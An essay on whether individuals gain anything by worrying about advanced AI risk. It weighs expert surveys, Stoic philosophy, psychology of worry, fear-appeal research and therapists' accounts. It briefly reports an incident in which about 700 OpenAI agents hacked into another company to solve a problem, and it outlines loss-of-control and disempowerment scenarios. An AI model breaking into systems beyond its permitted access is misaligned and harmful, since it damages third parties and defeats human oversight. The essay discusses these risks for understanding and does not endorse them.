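# Is it useful for individuals to worry about advanced AI, or better to build skills and work on safety?

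## What does it mean to worry about advanced AI, and why is its usefulness disputed?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that can match or outdo people across a wide range of intellectual work. Many researchers, and a growing share of the public, think such systems could do severe harm, with human extinction as the worst case. People who take this risk seriously have to decide for themselves whether to worry, carry on as before, learn new skills, or help make AI safer. They reach different answers partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because they use the word "worry" for several different things.

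### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) includes any system that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. A person's timeline is how likely they think each possible arrival date for such AI is.

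Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. AI safety work is broader and includes any paid or unpaid work meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, so a policy analyst, a security engineer and an office manager at a research institute may all be doing it. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful.

Concern is a judgement that a risk is serious, and a person can hold it without distress. A safety researcher, for example, may think the danger from AI is enormous and still sleep well. Worry is repeated thinking about possible bad outcomes, and it is usually unpleasant. A student may lie awake worrying about human extinction even though they think it very unlikely. Anxiety is the emotional and bodily state of anticipating a threat, and it is a disorder only when it persists and impairs daily life.

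Much of the argument about whether worry is useful confuses judging the risk serious with having unpleasant, repeated thoughts about it. People who call worry pointless tend to mean the thoughts, such as those that keep a student awake, while people who say others should worry more tend to mean that more people should judge the risk serious. Both can be right. They can still disagree about whether the repeated thoughts add anything once a person has made that judgement. The answer depends partly on efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it, because worry without that belief doesn't lead to action. It also depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. A person can feel very effective and still change little if somebody else would have done the same work.

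### What people fear

The most prominent fear is loss of control. People set goals for AI systems, but the systems work out many of the steps themselves, some of which may be dangerous or illegal. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a small example from the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into another company to solve a problem. Loss of control could go badly even without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on a system that is indifferent to people but wipes them out while pursuing another goal, because most goals could use resources that humans are using now. It also cites Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, a slower route in which several parts of society drift away from human influence without any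 machine seizing power, and their interactions make the result hard to reverse.

Qureshi argues that advanced AI is a cause for concern because it could progress very quickly. Developers can run as many copies of an AI worker as their hardware allows. If such workers take over AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and some researchers think this automation could squeeze a century of progress into a decade. Institutions would then have very little time to notice and correct mistakes. She adds that some of the danger doesn't require AGI, because malicious people could use weaker systems to design biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.

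That is the second fear, misuse, and it overlaps with a third, concentration of power, where a group uses AI to gain and keep power over everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts on one version of this, democracies becoming authoritarian. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and if AI advances rapidly, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of those eight will have become authoritarian by 2040.

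Losing work is the most ordinary of these fears and, for many people, the most immediate. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told the Washington Post, in remarks relayed by Infobae, that people who lose a job can also lose their sense of purpose because they have put so much of themselves into a career. This fear differs in kind from the others because an individual can prepare for losing a job, while private preparation does very little against extinction.

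### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round and includes two variants of this question, one that names humans' inability to control AI as the cause and one that sets a limit of 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in that round put the chance above 10%. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers from the 1,321 researchers who took the general question ranged from 0% to 100%.

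AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the median answer to the general question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 (10%) replied. People who find the subject alarming may be more likely to answer, which would push the figures up. On the other hand, staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round was tilted towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the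 survey's leader replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method, and conceded that a terse write-up of the 2022 round might be partly to blame. The main difficulty would remain even with a perfect sample, because nobody can check such numbers against a record of past extinctions. The survey is good evidence that a large part of the field does not dismiss the possibility, but poor evidence that the chance is 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

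Two other studies used different participants and different definitions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel, along with superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, assuming business as usual.

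| Who answered | What counted | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
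| Delphi experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The estimates depend heavily on their definitions. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but would not count in the panel's question about mass death. That question would also exclude a world in which everybody survives under the permanent rule of machines, although AI Impacts would count it. A reader who sees "a 10% chance of catastrophe" in a headline needs to know which definition it uses. The panel's written reasons are at least as informative as its numbers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action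 before a very large one.

Some individuals give much higher estimates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics and left Google to speak freely about AI, at 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown first. These people are informed, but they chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

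Even if people agreed on the danger of advanced AI, they could still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The researchers agreed more about safety research, with 72% in favour of doing more of it.

### The view that the worry is misplaced

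The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a leading alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained tools. They argue that after a laboratory develops a new capability, firms, hospitals and governments take decades to build products around it and change how they work, which gives society time to find faults and respond. They accept that AI can do harm and want to make society resilient to it, but they reject drastic measures based on the expectation of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

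They and Qureshi disagree mainly about whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did. She thinks it may not, because those inventions still needed human labour to develop and apply them, and AI could supply that labour itself. Neither side has a precedent that settles the question. The break-in by OpenAI's agents is a reason to be less confident that people will keep control of such tools, though one hack is far less serious than losing control over a civilisation.

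According to Scientific American, other critics complain that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws discussion, research and regulation away from harms AI already does through discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to labour rights. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* supports them with a survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

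This conflicts with the AI Impacts figures less than it seems to. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name something else as their greatest worry, as Portfolio also observes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, so the ranking is much the same in both. The charge of distraction is harder to assess for society as a whole, but these concerns do compete for the time of one person with a few free hours a week.

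If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an individual mainly loses the reason for urgency. Learning to work with AI and working against its misuse would still make sense.

### How common concern is

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the share has barely changed since.

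The overall share has stayed flat, but age groups have moved in different directions. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among those aged 50 to 64, it reached 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 47%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question had a longer wording, which described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but this difference matters little because the shorter wording gave almost the same result, 38%, a year later.

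The question behind these numbers is about daily life, so they don't measure fear of extinction. Respondents compare their concern with their excitement, so someone who feels a great deal of both is counted with the 37% who chose "equally". The question leaves out how strong the concern is, how often it comes to mind, whether it causes distress and whether the person has done anything about it. In the terms above, it measures something close to concern, and we can learn almost nothing from it about worry or anxiety.

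In other Pew questions, McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) reports a February survey in which 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on society and 37% expected one on themselves, so some of the concern among young adults is for other people.

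### How the question became personal

For years this was a question for a small community of researchers and their readers. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a partly joking post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". He advised readers to stop pinning their hopes on survival and to value actions that would improve humanity's chances, however poor. So many people responded that Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, began to collect what people were writing about how to live with such a belief.

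The collection, as updated in April 2023, held most of the positions that people take today. Jeffrey Ladish disliked the resignation in Yudkowsky's phrase and proposed that people look for the few lines of play that could still win, as a card player in a losing position would. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they had done their best, since the outcome was out of their hands. Anna Salamon argued that AI was an emergency, but one that burning oneself out would not help. The writer Justis compared a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and concluded that a risk of that size need not upend a life plan. His reasoning holds only if the probability is small, which the others doubted.

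The wider public joined the debate in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* notes that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, which many of the headlines left out. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon. He had contributed to the earlier round of advice under the name TurnTrout, arguing that a high probability of doom did not oblige anyone to be miserable.

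Within a day, Scribner (2026) explained the scenarios to readers of the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Therapists in Minnesota told CBS News, in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), that more of their clients were anxious about AI. People who had never heard the word "alignment" now faced a question that a few thousand forum readers had argued over in 2022, and they had no obvious way to act on the answer.

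### Four responses

One response to the prospect of advanced AI is to worry, in the sense of going over the bad outcomes again and again, though few people choose this deliberately. A second is to ignore it, either because the risk seems small or because nothing one does seems likely to affect it. A third is to prepare, using skills, savings and plans to help one's own life go tolerably well under several different futures. A fourth is to contribute to AI safety through a career, a donation or a few hours of volunteering. A safety career may begin with a fellowship, a training programme of a few months in which newcomers do safety work under a mentor.

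A person can worry about AI, build skills and support safety work at the same time. An accountant might learn to use AI tools because her job depends on it, donate to a safety organisation, avoid reading about extinction in the evening, and still occasionally lose sleep over it.

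## Does worry lead people to act?

Someone who accepts the gloomiest estimates of the danger from AI can still think worrying is pointless. They might argue that worry is unpleasant, so it is worthwhile only if it leads a person to do something that improves the outcome. They might add that one person's actions cannot change whether advanced AI kills or disempowers everybody.

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus taught something similar about 1,900 years ago. His *Enchiridion*, which his student Arrian compiled, opens by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what isn't, such as our health, property and reputation. Epictetus warned that people who stake their happiness on things in the second group will be anxious and disappointed. The fate of humanity belongs in that group, since it isn't up to any one person.

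Epictetus still expected people to carry out their duties, but without fretting about the results. This is close to Duncan Sabien's advice that people judge themselves by whether they did their best. Epictetus objected to distress rather than concern, so a Stoic could work full-time on AI safety.

The argument from uselessness goes further than Epictetus did, and both of its premises are open to doubt. "Cannot change the outcome" is a much stronger claim than "is very unlikely to change the outcome", and how much one person can do is a difficult question. That premise is also only about extinction and similar disasters, so it doesn't apply to worries about things a person can plainly affect, such as their own savings. Philosophers have raised a more interesting objection to the other premise, that worry is worth having only for its effects on the outcome.

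### Anxiety about what to do

The philosopher Charlie Kurth defended anxiety in *The Anxious Mind* (2018) and later extended the argument to climate change with Panu Pihkala. Their paper *Eco-anxiety* (2022) uses "practical anxiety" to mean the unease people feel when they face a new or difficult choice. In the paper's example, someone's elderly mother needs medical care but has always wanted to stay out of a care home. Anxiety makes that person aware of how important the decision is and how unsure they are about it. It also pushes them to find out more and reduce the risks before they choose.

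Other kinds of anxiety have other effects. Existential anxiety is a reaction to the size of a threat. Social anxiety is about what other people will think, and it mostly makes people cautious. For example, a programmer might never mention AI risk at work because he fears his colleagues would take him for a crank. That fear doesn't help him decide whether the risk is real or what to do about it.

The Stoic argument has little force against practical anxiety. A student's practical anxiety is about whether to change her degree, which is up to her, even though whether AI turns out badly is not. Kurth and Pihkala think such anxiety should arise over questions like whether to change profession or bring more environmental responsibility into one's current job. People worried about AI ask themselves almost the same question.

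Some experiments support the claim that anxiety makes people think. In one group of studies, participants read news stories that challenged their views on affirmative action, economic policy or immigration. Those who became anxious looked for more information, and with a more open mind, than those who became angry, who preferred sources that agreed with them. The unpleasant feeling seems to matter too. Anxiety is less effective at alerting people when they have taken anti-anxiety drugs, or when experimenters mislead them into blaming their unease on something else, such as caffeine.

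These experiments offer encouraging evidence about how worry affects thinking, but little evidence about whether it leads people to act. Reading both sides of an argument about immigration takes an afternoon, while leaving a job takes months and may cost a salary. Someone anxious about AI could spend years reading about it without doing anything more.

Kurth and Pihkala also think that anxiety can be good apart from its results. They regard the climate activist Greta Thunberg's anxiety, for example, as a sign that she is properly sensitive to what matters, and Aristotle thought a virtuous person's emotions would show the same sensitivity. We don't tell a widow that her grief is pointless because it won't bring her husband back. By the same reasoning, a parent who became convinced that AI might kill his children and felt nothing would be failing to respond to something that matters.

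I think this reply succeeds against anyone who calls the anxiety irrational, but it gives worriers less than they may want.

An emotion can be fitting without being useful. One evening of anxiety may be as fitting as a hundred, but whether the additional evenings do any good is a question for psychology.

### Worry as planning and worry as avoidance

In 1983 the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues described worry as partly an attempt to solve a problem in one's head when the outcome is uncertain and may be bad. *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008) starts from such definitions and reviews when repeatedly thinking about a problem helps people and when it harms them.

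Tallis and Eysenck proposed in 1994 that worry has three uses as long as it is brief, controllable and objective. It interrupts what a person is doing, keeps reminding them of a threat they haven't dealt with, and motivates them to prepare. For example, a doctoral student might read about a fellowship in AI safety. Worry would interrupt her thesis work, return each time she noticed the unopened application form, and stop once she had sent it off.

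Borkovec also proposed that worry is a form of avoidance. People worry mostly in words, and words about a disaster cause a weaker physical reaction than a vivid picture of it does. Worrying therefore brings a little relief, which makes people more likely to do it again, and they never get as far as dealing with what they fear. *Does Repetitive Negative Thinking Influence Alcohol Use?*, a review of research on drinking, likewise describes worry as abstract, verbal and avoidant, and finds the same features in rumination, repetitive thought about past losses and low mood.

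Both accounts can be true of the same student in different weeks. According to Watkins, which one applies depends on how negative the thoughts are and on the person's state and situation. It also depends on whether the thinking is abstract (about causes, meanings and the importance of outcomes) or concrete (about particular circumstances and steps).

The experiments on concrete thinking are the most useful for someone who worries about AI, because people can change how they think more easily than their temperament. Pham, Taylor and colleagues had students repeatedly imagine the steps towards a high exam grade. They studied more and got better grades than students who imagined already having the grade and students who only tracked their studying. The exercise worked partly by increasing planning and partly by reducing anxiety, which is some evidence against the theory that anxiety motivates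 people to act.

In another experiment, Watkins and Baracaia gave people questions to think about while they tried to solve social problems. Questions such as "Why did this problem happen?" made people who had recovered from depression worse at solving the problems. Questions such as "How are you deciding what to do next?" removed the difficulty that currently depressed patients usually have with such problems. Someone who asks every night whether everyone is going to die has no next step to take, but if he asks which two people could tell him whether his experience is useful to a safety organisation, he can write to them.

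Confidence and ability also matter. Davey and colleagues found that worry went with more active coping and more searching for information after controlling for people's general tendency to be anxious. They suspected that worry becomes pathological when someone trying to solve a problem doesn't trust any of the solutions. Among managers in the financial sector, those who worried more did better work if they were able and worse work if they were less able. Some people, whom psychologists call defensive pessimists, do better when they rehearse everything that could go wrong before an exam or a social event. However, the researchers picked defensive pessimists with a record of success, so the technique may not help a beginner.

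Few people have a record of success at preventing AI catastrophes, and nobody can be confident that they know the solution, so worry about the problem as a whole is unlikely to be productive. Worry is more likely to help a security engineer who is concerned about one server, because the engineer is more likely to have fixed similar problems before and to know what to do.

### Studies that measured worry before behaviour

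A survey that finds more worry among people who act can't show whether the worry or the action came first. Some health researchers have therefore measured worry first and then tracked what people did. In a study by Dijkstra and Brosschot, which Watkins describes, smokers who worried more about their physical health were more likely to try to quit over the next eight months. The association was especially strong among smokers who were confident they could quit but had been denying or explaining away the risks.

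Among former smokers, however, worry predicted a return to smoking when they had little confidence in themselves and denied the risks. Worry about the same danger was associated with opposite behaviour, depending on what people believed they could do.

Research on breast cancer is also mixed. Hay, McCaul and Magnan combined 12 studies that measured women's worry about the disease and later recorded whether they examined their breasts or had a mammogram. More worried women were slightly but reliably more likely to do so. Other research links a tendency to ruminate with delay in telling a health professional about symptoms. The findings may differ because booking a mammogram is a well-defined task, while a woman who reports a lump must wait to hear whether she has the disease she dreads.

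Following people over time gives better evidence, but it still doesn't prove that worry made them act. A woman whose mother had breast cancer has more reason to worry and more reason to go for screening, and her doctor may be pressing her to go. She might have had the mammogram even if she hadn't worried. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of the reasons for it, researchers need to choose at random which people to frighten.

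### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it, since the 1950s. Early results suggested that these messages could backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to alarming messages that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953. People let their attention wander, turn on the person warning them, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat.

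Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992 is meant to predict who will react defensively to a warning. According to the model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no further attention. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it.

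When frightened people believe that a recommended action would work and that they can take it, they try to control the danger by taking it. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, usually through denial, avoidance or anger at the messenger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative Fear*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, uses the same distinction.

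The model plausibly explains some indifference to AI. A reader might learn that a typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10%, and be unable to think of anything to do about it. Within a day or two, that reader may decide that the researchers are exaggerating, and then look to other people like someone who was never worried.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and several rival theories with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. It covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Every study was an experiment in which researchers showed some people a more frightening message than others, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

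The average effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who saw the more frightening message moved further in the recommended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but useful for a cheap leaflet.

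| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without a statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |
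| Environmental and social topics only | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they assured people that the action would help or that they could manage it, which supports part of Witte's prediction. Witte also predicted that frightening messages without such assurance would backfire, but on average they still had a small positive effect.

Some experiments fit Witte's model much better than the average does. Wong and Cappella tested anti-smoking messages on smokers and found that the frightening version had an effect of 0.81 on intentions when efficacy was high and −0.01 when it was low. In a much smaller study, Smalec and Klingle found effects of 1.40 and −0.60. But Ordoñana and colleagues found almost no difference, with effects of 0.52 when the message dealt with efficacy and 0.59 when it didn't. The effects varied so much between studies that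 the average is a poor guide to any particular message.

Witte's theory is about people who believe they can't do anything, but the meta-analysis compared messages that mentioned efficacy with messages that didn't. Most smokers know that it is possible to stop smoking, whether or not a leaflet mentions it. Somebody who has just read that superintelligence is unstoppable may feel far more helpless than the participants in these studies did, so the finding that fear appeals rarely backfire is weaker reassurance for AI than for cigarettes.

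### From the message to the deed

The meta-analysis covers frightening messages, but only 71 of its 248 samples included a direct measure of how afraid people felt. In those samples the messages did frighten people, with a large effect of 1.00, but the experiments seldom tested whether the fear was what changed their minds. The messages may also have made people angry or disgusted, or told them something they didn't know. A fear appeal can raise both concern and anxiety, as defined earlier, and the results don't show which of them mattered.

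Some psychologists doubt that fear leads directly to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety research, reports the view of Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions mainly help people learn from events afterwards. For example, a driver who gets a fright while overtaking on a dangerous bend forms a rule not to do it again. If this view is right, fear is less useful for preventing extinction from AI, because nobody would be left to learn from it. People might still learn from smaller frights, such as the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents.

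Most of the experiments were also short. Among the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could sort by timing, about four-fifths had their outcome measured on the same day as the message. The few studies that waited more than two weeks found effects at least as large, which is encouraging, but intending to floss more is a much smaller step than giving up a career.

There is less evidence on whether fear changes behaviour than on whether it changes attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for information. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. They showed participants a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and found no difference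 in how many got the vaccine.

Frightening messages also backfire occasionally. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One result doesn't overturn an average of 248 samples, but it is a reason to test a frightening message before sending it to millions of people.

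In the table, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. That estimate rests on only 21 samples and has a wide interval, so the extra fear could still help or harm, but there is no evidence here that a more gruesome account of human extinction is more persuasive. A single action was also easier to encourage than a repeated one. It may therefore work better to ask people to sign a letter or donate than to ask them to retrain, although the studies that recommended single actions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

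Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did have a clear effect (interval 0.24 to 0.63). Warnings about AI often describe the end of civilisation in detail and say much less about the reader.

### Climate worry

Climate change is a closer comparison to advanced AI than smoking is, because both threaten everyone and no individual can remove the danger. Kurth and Pihkala cite several studies in which people who felt more anxious about the environment were more likely to support environmental policies, act on them and look for information. *Measuring Eco-Anxiety with the Polish Version of the 13-Item Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale* calls this anxiety a "double-edged sword" because it is linked to both environmental action and poorer mental health.

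Most of this evidence is correlational, and there are at least three ways in which it could mislead.

The most serious problem is that people's beliefs could explain both their worry and their actions. Haltinner, Ladino and Sarachandra compared people who denied that humans are changing the climate with people who were unsure. The unsure group worried more and supported environmental policies more. Kurth and Pihkala take this as support for their view that uncertainty produces anxiety, which produces engagement. But someone who is sure there is no problem has no reason to worry or to pay for a solution. The unsure group might have supported the policies just as much if they had considered the evidence calmly.

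The distinction between concern and worry matters for AI. If concern causes both worry and action, then persuading people that the risk is serious would lead them to act, and encouraging them to dwell on it would only add distress. A correlation between worry and action would not show whether worry causes action or concern causes both.

Eco-anxiety is also hard to measure. *Eco-anxiety as a public health imperative* points out that it has no standard definition. One well-known study counted people as anxious if they reported a mixture of seven feelings, including guilt and shame. Guilty people tend to make amends, so a scale like that could predict recycling because it measures guilt, even if anxiety had no effect on recycling.

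Taking action may also change how much people worry. One activist told researchers that she was active because of her climate anxiety, and that being active reduced it. If many people are like her, a survey taken after they have become active will find less worry than they started with, and will understate how much worry led them to act. Activism might equally expose people to more bad news and make them worry more, in which case the survey would overstate the effect of worry.

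Experiments provide limited evidence that worry leads people to act. In one, people looked at advertisements about the dangers of electronic waste, and those who felt more anxious said the advertisement made them think more and had more favourable attitudes to its message. Kurth and Pihkala treat the follow-up analysis, a structural equation model, as evidence that the anxiety caused the thinking, which then changed the attitudes. Such a model shows whether the data fit an assumed order of causes, but it can't rule out that people who already cared about waste were both more anxious and more attentive. Other experiments link anxiety about pollution and climate change to interest in buying greener products and signing petitions, which are small steps but closer to action.

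The same frightening message can also have opposite effects on different people. Hart and Nisbet found that messages about climate change strengthened support for environmental measures among liberals and weakened it among conservatives. Many climate researchers have concluded from such results that fear appeals are, to quote a review by Reser and Bradley, "neither effective nor appropriate" for climate change. Kurth and Pihkala think this conclusion is premature, because few studies have tested fear appeals about climate change, and the appeals that leave people with some hope or sense of power look promising. Their view fits the results on efficacy better. Still, someone who already sees warnings about AI as company publicity might well react to a frightening one as the conservatives in Hart and Nisbet's study did.

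### When worry becomes too strong

Much of the disagreement about whether climate worry helps comes from treating mild unease and disabling anxiety as the same thing. In interviews, some people say anxiety keeps them from slipping back into old habits, such as flying. Others say they can't concentrate, or feel that the problem is far too big for them. One asked, "What does my tiny little self do?" This is how people usually feel the argument from uselessness.

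*Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* describes eco-anxiety as an adaptive response that can become harmful when it is severe and debilitating. Kurth and Pihkala similarly warn that intense anxiety can burn out people who act on it and make others apathetic as they try to escape it. They add that only a small share of people have clinical or otherwise high levels of environmental anxiety, so the disabling cases get disproportionate attention.

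If moderate worry encourages action and severe worry prevents it, the two effects could cancel out in a study that tests only for a straight-line relationship, and the study would find nothing. The fear-appeal experiments don't show whether there is such a turning point, or where it is, because their "high fear" condition was usually a frightening leaflet or film, which is much milder than months of lying awake.

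### Why AI is a harder case

None of the studies described above followed people who worried about AI to see whether they acted. Applying the results to AI means extrapolating from smoking, cancer screening, vaccines and the climate, which resemble AI least in efficacy, the factor that seems to matter most.

A smoker knows to quit, and a doctor can tell him how much it will help, but people worried about AI have no agreed equivalent. Experts disagree about whether development should go faster or slower, and a worried person may reasonably suspect that some well-meant actions would make things worse. Witte's model predicts that many people in this position will manage their fear by avoiding the subject. Watkins would expect others to keep worrying in the abstract, since they have no concrete steps to think about.

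Some people have acted on their worry, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic. But he had inside knowledge, an audience and a job at a leading AI company to give up, and most worried people have none of these. His case is also weak evidence of how often worry leads to action, because newspapers don't report on people who worried and did nothing.

A study that could answer the question would first measure separately how serious people think the risk is, how often they dwell on it, and whether they believe they can do anything useful. Six months or a year later, it would record what they had done, such as applying for a job, giving money or contacting a politician. If worry predicted action among people who had initially rated the risk as equally serious, the case that worry is useful would be much stronger. Researchers could also give a random half of the participants a short list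 of specific things to do. Witte's model implies that the list would make the most difference to those who were already frightened.

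## What does worry cost, and what relieves it?

Worry can make it harder to sleep, concentrate and enjoy other people's company, whether or not it leads to useful action. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* describes a mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She had read the latest predictions of doom and learned that people were using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. She compared the feeling to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her while she did other things. The article is one of several press reports in which therapists and patients describe what fear of AI is like.

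### What therapists hear

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who has practised for more than 17 years, told the New York Times that she had "never seen an existential threat like this", according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Most of her clients are successful technology workers who fear for their careers and the future of humanity, but clients outside the industry bring up AI too. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared the mood to depression over climate change. People feel that something is badly wrong and that acting would be futile, so the depression spreads into everything.

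Much of the worry about AI that therapists hear is about work rather than extinction. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, who most often hears the fear of becoming useless. Emma Kobil, a trauma counsellor in Denver, has had clients who lost their jobs to AI and were shocked that nobody needed their skills any more. Justin Matthews, one of the Minnesota therapists who spoke to CBS News, also attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty about jobs.

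Rachel Wood, a therapist who trains colleagues on the psychological effects of technology, asked a group of psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI. About half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. This is the closest these reports come to a count, but it counts therapists rather than clients, so a psychologist with one frightened client counts the same as one with thirty.

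All of this evidence is anecdotal. Therapists see people who have sought help and can usually pay for it, and journalists look for therapists who have something to say about AI. The reports are good evidence that some people suffer over AI, and in recognisable ways, but we can't tell from them how many people do, or whether those people would have been anxious about something else without AI.

### When worry becomes a clinical problem

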